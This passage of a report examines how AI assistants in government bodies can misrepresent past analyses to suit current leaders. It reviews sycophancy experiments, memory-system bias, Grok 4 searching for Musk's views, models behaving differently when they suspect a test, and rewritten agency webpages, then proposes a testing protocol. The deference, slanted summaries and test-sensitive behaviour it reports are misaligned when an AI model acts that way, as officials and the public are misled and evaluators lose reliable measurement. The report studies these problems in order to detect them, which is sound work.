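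Accuracy also depended on the kind of pressure. With the claim alone, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only slightly under the appeal to other researchers, from 31.8% to 28.3%, but a sceptical question cut it to 14.7%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Two Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters got nothing right under the appeal to authority, while the much smaller Gemma model had held steady. Qwen2.5-32B scored 36% with the claim alone and 66.5% with the full context.

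These models are far smaller than the ones officials use, and choosing a letter is very different from writing a briefing. The pressure was also cruder than most ministers would apply. Each of the pressure prompts ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that changed its answer was partly following an instruction. The experiment is evidence that a model can change its answer under pressure even with the document in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence of how often a current assistant would do so.

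### Separating evidence from a superior's wishes

When new evidence and a superior's wishes favor the same answer, it is unclear which one caused a model to change its answer. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two effects by adding the evidence alone, the pressure alone, and both together. In one scenario, a patient has a respiratory illness that could be viral or bacterial, and the model judges whether the patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a laboratory culture that grows harmful bacteria, along with new signs of infection in the lung. The pressure comes from a clinic director who wants a prescription today, before the holiday closure.

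In every comparison case, the model reads a note in the file and a message from the director, and only their content changes. When the evidence is left out, the file still has a provisional note in favour of antibiotics but no new medical fact. The director only asks to receive the final decision in cases without the pressure.

The same design works for the ministry. Suppose the statement is "The programme raised earnings in rural areas", and the model gives the probability that it is true. The evidence is a newly found set of rural results showing a gain, and the pressure is a minister who wants to hear that the programme worked there. In this invented example, the model gives these probabilities:

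| | Minister neutral | Minister wants a yes |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 20 | 35 |
| New rural results | 60 | 70 |

Write Y₀₀ for the top left, Y₀₁ for the top right, Y₁₀ for the bottom left and Y₁₁ for the bottom right. The effect of evidence, E, is the average change down the columns, and the effect of pressure, P, is the average change across the rows:

E = ½[(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)] = ½[40 + 35] = 37.5

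P = ½[(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)] = ½[15 + 10] = 12.5

The difference, Q = E − P, is 25, so this model responds more to evidence than to the minister. In half of the scenarios, evidence and pressure both count against the statement, and the signs are reversed.

A small P can be deceptive. If pressure raised the probability by 15 points in one row and lowered it by 15 in the other, P would be zero although the minister had moved the answer both times. Guo and Cui therefore also average the changes without their signs:

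A = ½[|Y₀₁ − Y₀₀| + |Y₁₁ − Y₁₀|]

This would be 15 in that case. They also asked the models for a verdict (oppose, uncertain or support) and for a recommended action on a five-step scale. These answers have no natural units, so the researchers ran each condition three times and compared each answer without pressure to each answer with pressure, which gives nine pairs. The effect is the share of pairs that moved in the favoured direction minus the share that moved the other way. Suppose the three answers without pressure were "oppose, uncertain, uncertain" and the three with pressure were "uncertain, support, support". Seven pairs would have moved towards support and two would be ties, so the effect would be 7/9, or 0.78.

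The main study used 36 scenarios from 12 fields, including public policy, and two small models:

| Model and type of answer | Evidence (E) | Pressure (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, verdict | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, recommended action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recommended action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen's verdicts followed the evidence more than the pressure, but its recommendations followed the pressure more than the evidence. A ministry's assistant that behaved like this could correctly report that the evaluators found an effect only in cities, then recommend extending the programme to the countryside because the minister wanted to. A test that checked only the reported finding would miss the unsupported recommendation. The result needs some caution because Qwen may have misread the scale. Its recommendations moved the right way when evidence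 favoured the statement but the wrong way when evidence counted against it.

When the models gave probabilities, Llama moved against the pressure by 8.6 points on average and hardly responded to the evidence (0.6 points). Its Q of 9.2 therefore looked healthy but came almost entirely from moving against the pressure. An instruction to resist pressure had a similar effect on Gemma3-12B, a third model that the researchers ran on 12 of the scenarios. P fell by 9.0 points, but A rose by 6.7, so the instruction had turned some of the deference into opposition. A combined instruction, to revise on real evidence and not on requests, worked better for Gemma, raising its response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points. The gains for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to rely on.

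The choice of neutral message also changed the results. When the director's neutral message asked the panel to apply the case record consistently, Qwen's recommendations seemed to show no pressure effect (−0.04). When it simply asked for the final decision, the effect was 0.26. The request for consistency had reminded the model to be careful, which hid the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Anyone writing a paired-question test for a ministry could easily make the same mistake.

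The director's message is hard to call pure pressure, because a clinic director presumably knows some medicine. The director's opinion is therefore weak evidence about the patient, and from the argument by Shapira and colleagues we would expect the answer to shift somewhat. This is much less of a problem for past analyses, because a new minister's hopes for the programme are no evidence of what somebody wrote in 2014.

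### Summaries written for donors

Policy bodies also deliberately ask for tailored accounts. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, depends on donors with different priorities. *Can AI Actually Understand Independent Evidence?*, published by its evaluation staff in May 2026, describes a pilot in which ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot each summarized six independent studies and reviews for four donors, producing 72 summaries. A brief written by a person set out each donor's priorities, past funding and preferred language, and the assistant was told to mirror that language.

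One team member scored the summaries for accuracy, specificity, clarity and fit with the donor. Claude scored highest overall and led on accuracy and fit. Copilot scored slightly lower overall but cited more programmes and figures. ChatGPT wrote the clearest text but the most generic, and a third of its summaries needed substantial revision. All three did worse on the detailed country studies from Uganda and Bangladesh than on the other reviews, apparently because they oversimplified the studies' methods and qualifications.

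The staff acknowledged that they hadn't tried other wordings of the request and had chosen studies that suited the exercise. They also acknowledged that more specific donor briefs produced better scores, so a high score partly reflected how well a donor documents its interests. They didn't measure whether checking a draft took less time than writing one. They concluded that the assistants could be used for drafting but not for publishing.

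The pilot's main gap in testing for sycophantic reframing was that it had no untailored summary to compare with. It scored summaries on how well they fit the donor, so a summary could score higher by leaving out a result the donor wouldn't like. The accuracy score would reflect a false statement but perhaps not an omission. CGIAR's staff named softened caveats and studies rebuilt around the wrong theme among the errors they feared. But they would have needed a neutral summary of each study, with a list of its main points, to see whether a disappointing result appeared in the summaries for three donors but not in the fourth.

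### What is known about the strongest models

The tests of Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two GPT-5.6 models are the most current independent results here, and they show that strong models can differ greatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 somewhat older models. Before the models received any profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, and several Claude models had rates near the low end. A policy body can't infer much about its own assistant from an average over models like these.

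In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 is also the model that adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time, but both results can be true because the tests differ and Sonnet 4.6 might have done worse still. The card also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. That may be a mild version of the overcorrection in Gemma. An assistant that exaggerated the dissent to every minister would misreport the evaluation too.

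Models can also recognize tests, which makes developers' results harder to interpret. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model is more candid when it suspects a test, a minister would see more sycophancy than the auditors did.

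None of these tests gave a current model a whole evaluation and varied only what a superior hoped to hear. The climate experiment used real assessments, but its prompts included at most about 5,000 characters from them, or some 800 words. The 2014 evaluation is fifty times as long. The tests involving the clinic director and the other superiors used small models and cases of a few sentences.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) is a closer match on length. Models summarize Swiss court rulings for different readers, and a judge lists the key legal points in a neutral summary that are missing from the tailored one, then scores the bias from 0 to 10. However, the tailored summaries are meant to help the reader's side, so the study measures slant that was requested.

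The length of a past document probably affects how a model can slant it to please a minister. If a finding is three sentences long, the model has to drop or distort one of them. A 40,000-word report contains enough accurate sentences to support several different impressions, so the model can select the sentences that suit the minister without writing anything false.

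## How the preferences of current leaders reach the assistant

In most tests of sycophancy, the pressure arrives with the question. A leader's preferences can also shape an answer before anybody asks one. In the invented ministry, where the new minister favours the job-training programme, this could happen by five routes:

| Route | Who acts | What happens in the ministry | Is intent needed? | Trace |
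|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the record | Whoever controls the files or website | Staff replace the page on the 2014 evaluation with new text | Yes, to make the edit, but not to mislead | Old copies, if anyone kept them |
| Curating the index | Records or IT staff | They load "current policy" only, which leaves out the 2019 follow-up | No | A list of indexed documents, if one exists |
| Writing standing instructions | The supplier or the ministry's administrators | They add "reflect the ministry's priorities" | No | The instructions, which users rarely see |
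| Storing notes on users | Users, mostly without noticing | The software notes that an adviser believes training works | No | The stored notes |
| Choosing the model | Buyers and those who write their rules | A contract penalizes answers that the government considers slanted | Not always | The contract and any test results |

### Removed and rewritten pages

The US National Climate Assessments, which Koneru and colleagues used to test models under pressure, are a recent example of the first route. A 1990 law requires a new assessment every four years. By June 30, 2025, the existing ones had disappeared from federal websites without explanation, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *National Climate Assessments Removed from Federal Websites*. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had cancelled a key contract for the next assessment and dismissed the experts working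 on it.

The White House first told reporters that NASA would house the reports, according to the Associated Press story *Major climate change reports are removed from U.S. websites* (PBS, 2025). On July 3 NASA promised to host all of them, but it reversed this less than two weeks later. Its press secretary told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the programme behind the assessments had met its legal duty by presenting them to Congress, and that NASA had "no legal obligations" to host the data. In early July, ABC News (2025) found that anyone could still download all of the reports from the repository of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

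An assistant's answers about the assessments now depend on when and where its software collected documents. If the software copied the official site in May 2025, the assistant can still quote the findings, but its links are dead. If the software first visited in July, the assistant has nothing from that site and may answer from its training. An automatic link check like the one Rao and colleagues tested could then delete genuine citations to the assessments, unless it also looked for an archived copy.

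The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, kept its page on vaccines and autism but changed the message. The earlier page said that research showed no link and cited a CDC study from 2013, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025). New text that appeared on November 19, 2025 described the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do.

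Several CDC officials blamed the change on political appointees in the health department, who they said had acted without the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, later said in an interview that he had ordered the change himself. The department told ABC News that it was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link between vaccines and autism, according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025).

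No number of studies could meet the new page's standard, because research can show that any effect is smaller than a certain size but not that it is exactly zero. By the same reasoning, the ministry could write that its evaluations "have not ruled out" a lasting gain in earnings, no matter how many follow-ups found none.

An assistant that indexes the current page would report the new wording accurately and cite a genuine CDC document. That is the right answer for someone asking about the agency's present position, but someone asking what the CDC's research found needs the 2013 study, which the new page did not alter. An assistant with only the web page can't tell these questions apart. It also can't report that the position changed if its software replaced the old copy of the page with the new one.

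The new version of the page kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee, and added an asterisk pointing to an explanatory footnote. If an assistant's software splits the page into passages and loses the footnote, one passage will contain the heading and another will contain the opposite claim. Two officials who word the question differently could then get contradictory answers from the same page, each with a correct citation.

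For an assistant's users, a rewritten page is probably worse than a missing one. If a page is missing, the assistant may say it found nothing, which could prompt an official to look elsewhere, but if the page has been rewritten, the assistant gives a confident answer and attributes it to the agency. Journalists quoted the CDC's old and new wording side by side within days, but nobody outside the ministry reads its internal page on job training, so a change there would go unnoticed unless the software kept earlier versions.

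### An index without the awkward documents

An institution can leave a finding out of an assistant's answers without editing or deleting anything. After June 2025, an assistant for city planners that indexed only the official climate site would have found no national assessment, while one that also indexed NOAA's repository would have found them all. Their source lists might differ by only one line. The assessments could be missing from the first assistant's answers even if the people who took the site down didn't know the assistant existed and its maintainers didn't notice that the site was gone.

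Rules for choosing documents can sound neutral and still favour the current leadership. "Index only documents that reflect current policy" is a sensible rule for a help desk that tells citizens which benefits they can claim. If the ministry applied it to an assistant meant to serve as its memory, the rule would admit the minister's new strategy but exclude the 2019 follow-up. Adding documents can have a similar effect, since a dozen speeches praising the programme could crowd the dissent out of the search results, much as saved answers can.

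US government editors produced a selective record of this kind before language models existed. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The State Department's 1989 volume on those years in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its official series of diplomatic documents, left out the CIA's part in the coup. The documents in it were genuine, but those that would have revealed the operation were still secret. Warren Cohen, who chaired the series' advisory committee of outside historians, resigned in protest in 1990.

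An assistant that used only the 1989 volume could describe Mosaddegh's fall without mentioning the CIA and still score 1.0 for faithfulness. Historians quickly noticed the volume's omission because they already knew about the coup, partly from a memoir that one of its organizers had published ten years earlier. Few readers would know that an evaluation of job training was missing. Its authors might notice, but some will have left the institution.

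The official reason for withholding the Iranian records was secrecy, rather than a wish to flatter anyone. Readers often can't tell from a selection alone whether someone wanted to mislead, protect a source or save effort, and the motive doesn't change the result for those who rely on the selection.

### Instructions that nobody asked for

Most assistants receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. The supplier usually writes part of it, and the institution can add its own instructions. A single sentence in the prompt can affect every answer, and the person asking normally doesn't see it.

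The best-known case of a leader's views reaching a model happened without such a sentence. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched online for Musk's stance before giving an opinion (Associated Press, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, The Star, 2025). xAI said the question "What do you think?" had triggered this, in an explanation that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

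Willison had guessed much the same after getting Grok to print its instructions. They didn't mention Musk, and they included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides on controversial subjects. So the model favoured its owner's views despite that instruction, and apparently nobody had intended it.

xAI responded by changing the prompt and publishing the new text. The prompt now told Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements, Musk's in particular, because this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI added that it was also working on a fix to the model itself. That was a sensible admission, since the prompt had not caused the behaviour in the first place.

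A ministry could reproduce this by accident. Its prompt might begin "You are the assistant of the Ministry of Labour", and its index might contain the minister's speeches. If an official asked "What do we think about job training?", a model that interpreted "we" as the leadership would look up the speeches. It would be less likely to do so for "What did the 2014 evaluation find?", which isn't a request for an opinion. Nobody seems to have tested either question on a policy body's assistant. Outsiders caught the behaviour in Grok because they could see its searches and obtain its prompt, but an official may not be able to see either for the ministry's assistant.

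### Notes about the people who ask

Many assistants now carry information from one conversation to the next. A memory system saves short notes about a user (such as "believes that training raises earnings") and inserts the relevant ones into later prompts. A minister's adviser may therefore influence an answer in June through a passing remark that they made in March and have since forgotten.

*Recalling Too Well*, a study from the company Writer, tested what this does to a model's answers. The researchers took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree. For each, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a belief that would lead to the wrong answer. Later they asked the question itself, giving the model either the whole earlier conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it.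 They counted how often a model that had been right without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Moral dilemmas | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or about 35 words, per dilemma. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate on moral dilemmas rose from 1.6% when the model was given the whole conversation to 40.2% when it was given Mem0's notes.

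The extraction seems to cause most of the problem, because it kept what the user believed and dropped the assistant's objections. When the researchers made the simulated assistant critical instead of supportive, Mem0's rate on moral dilemmas fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also conceded the point, it fell to 6.9%. Accurate notes had an equally large effect in the other direction. On the moral dilemmas that a model had first got wrong, notes of a user's correct belief led it to the right answer at least 72% of the time.

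The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, starting from a rate of 41.0%. A warning that the notes might be mistaken opinions lowered it to 26.5%. Extracting notes from the assistant's replies as well lowered it to 20.3%, but the notes then often presented the assistant's correction as part of the user's own view. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides lowered it most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved the model's recall of facts from long conversations. The summaries were about as long as the notes, so the gain came from what they kept. The rate was still about twice the rate for the whole conversation, and the researchers expect summaries to work less well as conversations accumulate and contradict each other.

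Asking what the 2014 evaluation found is more like asking a science question than posing a moral dilemma, so the smaller increases, of about two percentage points, are probably the better guide for a ministry. Asking whether the programme was worth it is closer to posing a moral dilemma.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, got a less encouraging result for keeping whole conversations. They tested seven memory systems with two models on five tasks, which cover factual questions, memories that don't apply to the current case, conflicts between memory and evidence, preferences that have changed, and legitimate personalization. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer suggested by the user's remark on 18.7% of factual questions. This rose to 32.7% with the whole past dialogue and to between 32.0% and 42.7% with the memory systems. Keeping the whole dialogue was therefore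 no better than using the best memory system.

The two studies' results may differ because of what the conversations contained. In *Recalling Too Well*, the user and assistant discussed the misconception, so the full text often included a correction. In *MemSyco-Bench*, the misleading information was meant to look like an ordinary detail about a user's habits or experience, and the conversation may not have included a correction. An adviser's passing remark is more like the misleading information in *MemSyco-Bench*.

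An assistant can also keep following a stored preference after it is out of date. After a user's preference changed, DeepSeek followed the old one 16.3% of the time when given the whole dialogue, 41.4% with Mem0 and 48.6% with another memory system, LightMem. The ministry's assistant might likewise keep tailoring its answers to the previous minister after a reshuffle.

Telling DeepSeek to use memory only where appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points when the full dialogue conflicted with evidence, but lowered it by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforced answers that memory had already shaped. Officials who check an assistant's answers this way could make them less accurate.

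A long session can change a model's stated positions even without stored notes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on 51 political statements, had them read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and asked again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched the web and chose their own reading, the rates were 1.7% to 10.8%. Deliberate argument had the largest effects. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs.

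A model's stated position doesn't reliably show whether it has drifted. After its own web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated views but 9.9% of the choices it made in tasks that implied a view. All these models are from 2025, and the experiment measured opinions, so it is unclear how much a model's account of a specific report would drift. Still, an official who spends a morning working on the minister's speeches with the assistant and then asks about the 2014 evaluation in the same session creates much the same conditions.

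### Rules for buying a neutral model

Governments can also specify what kind of model their agencies may buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which restricts agencies to language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

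The order's first example was a model whose pictures changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. That distorts the historical record, and a government has good reason not to pay for it. But the order's definition of DEI also covers the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many past government analyses discuss.

The budget office followed in December 2025 with its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Suppliers must provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask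 for system prompts, the results of bias tests that use pairs of politically opposed questions, features that make a model cite its sources, and other items. Axios observed in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that the result reads more like the rules for any high-risk contract than a campaign against "wokeness". The Department of Energy applied the guidance to its own contracts in May 2026 through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

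The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. Suppliers objected that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. One industry coalition argued that companies reselling other firms' models cannot generally guarantee neutrality (K. Sophie Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It mostly drops the disputed phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that models' answers are accurate and indicate uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

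Much of this would help preserve past analyses. A model that acknowledges uncertainty should keep the words "medium confidence", and one that cites its sources lets an official check the 4%. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially worsens bias or truthfulness, which could help when a supplier's newer model is less faithful than the old one, as has happened. A government that bought models without such terms would still get its suppliers' judgements about what is neutral, but it would know less about those judgements.

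The main criticism is that nobody independent checks compliance. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aims but objects that suppliers evaluate themselves, that user complaints can go to the supplier instead of the government, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where "practicable". Hickok's organization and others had told the budget office that Grok was neither neutral nor objective, but the government still expanded its use. Hickok also argues that language models have no way to establish facts at all, which is too strong a claim about an assistant with the source in its prompt, because such an assistant can at least report what the document contains.

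Another worry is who decides what counts as slanted. Under the new clause, the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Suppose a department's archive holds a 2015 evaluation of training against unconscious bias. An assistant can't summarize it without using the concept. The exception in the executive order should protect the summary, since the user asked for it. But a supplier that fears suspension has a reason to tune the model away from such subjects, even if no official orders it to, and the user would see only a vaguer summary. There is no public evidence that a supplier has done this, and it would be hard to get because changes in training aren't public, though contracts often are.

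The tests also need an answer key, and the quoted wording of the clause doesn't settle what it should be. If a model's answer is that studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, a tester could mark it accurate based on the evidence or inaccurate based on the CDC's current page.

### What a new government may change

Voters elect governments partly to do things differently, which is a serious objection to treating every change of message as a distortion. Civil servants have no right to preserve a policy by building it into software. The minister may close the job-training programme or expand it, give the 2014 evaluation little weight, and commission a new study. The minister may also publish a page arguing that the evaluators were wrong, and have the public website's assistant lead with it when someone asks for the government's position. Agencies routinely replace out-of-date advice,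 and they don't have to keep every old page on their main websites.

None of this gives the minister authority over what the evaluators found in 2014. An election changes who decides what the ministry does next without adding any information about participants' earnings. If the minister suspects that the evaluators were biased, analysts can argue this in a reanalysis published under their own names, and readers can compare it with the original evaluation. The previous government was also elected, and parliament needs to see what officials knew at the time to judge whether a change of course was reasonable.

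Positions and findings are hard to separate in practice. The CDC's old sentence about vaccines both gave the agency's advice and summarized research. New leaders were entitled to change the advice, and they are accountable for doing so. But the new text also describes the research, and a change of leadership doesn't make that description true.

In 1991, after the dispute over the Iran volume, Congress set similar limits for the diplomatic record. The law requires *Foreign Relations of the United States* to be a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" record, published within 30 years of the events. Editors must include records that support alternatives to the policy adopted, and they must mark every deletion in the text. They may not omit facts of major importance to a decision, or leave anything out to conceal "a defect of policy". A committee of outside historians oversees the series.

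The law still lets the government keep secrets, as long as the published volume doesn't look complete when it isn't. Under the same rule, the administration could have taken down the climate assessments site if it had left a notice and a link to the copies at NOAA. If a ministry had withheld or withdrawn a document on the subject of a question, the assistant's answer would have to include that fact.

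The State Department published the missing Iranian documents only in 2017, 26 years after the law and 64 years after the coup. Part of the delay came from officials who did not want to upset nuclear negotiations with Iran.

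## How an institution can test and protect its assistant

A law can require an institution to mark what it has withheld, but someone still has to notice when an assistant misreports a document it has. Usually only the official who reads the answer can notice this.

### What readers check

Readers rarely open the sources that an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's model writes above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, and most Google searches matter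 less than a ministerial briefing, so the 1% is not an estimate of how often officials would open sources.

People seem to check more often when accuracy is their task. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. Some professional readers also skip this step. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references in research papers, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 13 of 75 authors who use AI had cited papers it suggested without reading them.

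A citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it. In an experiment with 4,927 people, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that participants who saw AI answers with reference links trusted them more than participants who saw similar answers without links. The effect was just as large when the links were broken or invented. Checking citations seems to help. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who had checked randomly chosen citations trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citations. But the comparison rests on 193 checked questions, and people may have checked because they already had doubts.

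Opening the links in an assistant's answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how people respond when they see only true evidence that someone has selected for them. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and an AI agent then gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the guess was confirmed, although the sequence fits both rules.

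| How the AI chose the next sequence | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the default model, participants became slightly more confident in their guesses but almost never found the rule. Every sequence they saw would have passed a claim-by-claim check for faithfulness.

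No irrationality is needed for this to happen. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the earnings gain from the job-training programme lasted. The official expects 80% of the ministry's documents to be favourable if it lasted and 40% if it faded. Each favourable document then doubles the odds, so three of them raise the official's estimate from 60% to 92%. That is correct reasoning if the three documents are a fair sample. If the assistant chose them because they matched a hopeful question, they are almost no evidence about the programme. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this for an AI that generates examples from the user's own guess:

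E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence a person starts with, and d₁ is what the AI adds after hearing the guess. If people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, the group's average belief doesn't change, but each person who keeps returning with the same guess becomes more certain of it.

The puzzle was abstract, nothing depended on the answer, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes. More people also dropped out when the sequences were random. Officials know far more about job training than these participants knew about the rule, which should protect them somewhat, though less if the staff who remember the 2019 follow-up have left.

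Flattery is also hard to detect. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of them instructed to be sycophantic. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Afterwards, only seven students mentioned a difference in how agreeable the chatbots were. Five noticed something else, such as formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. Several blamed their own questions for the poorer answers. These students had used both versions within 90 minutes, whereas an official normally sees only one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of personal advice, found that participants described the AI as objective about equally often when it was sycophantic (7%) and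 when it wasn't (8%).

Users may prefer the less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, this version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without the instruction. But people who discussed policy topics with it rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying. The researchers can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. A ministry that chooses its assistant by user satisfaction could easily choose the more sycophantic one.

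### What checking costs

An assistant saves time only if

time to write unaided > time to prompt + time to check + time to correct

Suppose an official needs four hours to read the 2014 evaluation and write a one-page summary, and the assistant drafts one in a minute. If the draft contains ten claims and each takes three minutes to check against the cited page, checking them all takes half an hour. But finding omissions requires reading the whole 40,000-word report, which takes about two hours and 47 minutes at 240 words a minute. With both checks, the official saves about 40 minutes, before any corrections.

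These figures are invented, and CGIAR's pilot with donor summaries didn't measure review time. When CGIAR announced guidance on AI for its evaluators, it listed questions that participants had raised, including whether AI had made evaluations more cost-effective and how to get consistent outputs regardless of who is asking.

Checking answers for omissions takes much less time if somebody lists a report's main points once and keeps the list. If the list takes three hours to make and officials use it to check 50 answers, making it adds less than four minutes per answer. For new work, the evaluators could write the list when they publish. A ministry could require a full check before a decision that would be hard to reverse, and check only a random sample of routine answers.

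### A test for faithfulness, coverage and shift

The same lists make it possible to test the assistant before officials rely on it. A ministry could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 40 past analyses at random from the full register of publications. A sample from the assistant's index would hide whatever is missing from it. Add a few analyses with a known dissent, correction or contrary follow-up, and a few questions that the archive can't answer.
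2. Have two people who know the subject separately list each analysis's findings, caveats and dissents, without seeing the assistant's answers. They then settle their differences and mark the points whose omission could change a decision.
3. Ask a neutral question about each analysis, such as "What did the 2014 evaluation find?", several times in fresh sessions, because answers vary by chance.
4. Repeat it as a paired-question test, changing only the asker: an adviser who hopes the programme worked, one who hopes to close it, an auditor with no stated preference. Five such pairs per analysis make 200.
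5. Run everything once with the whole document in the prompt and once through the ordinary search. If a caveat survives only in the first run, the search is the likely cause.
6. Score each answer for faithfulness and coverage without knowing who asked. Then count the shifts, meaning pairs in which a listed point disappears, appears or changes strength in the direction the asker wanted.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the index or the standing instructions change.

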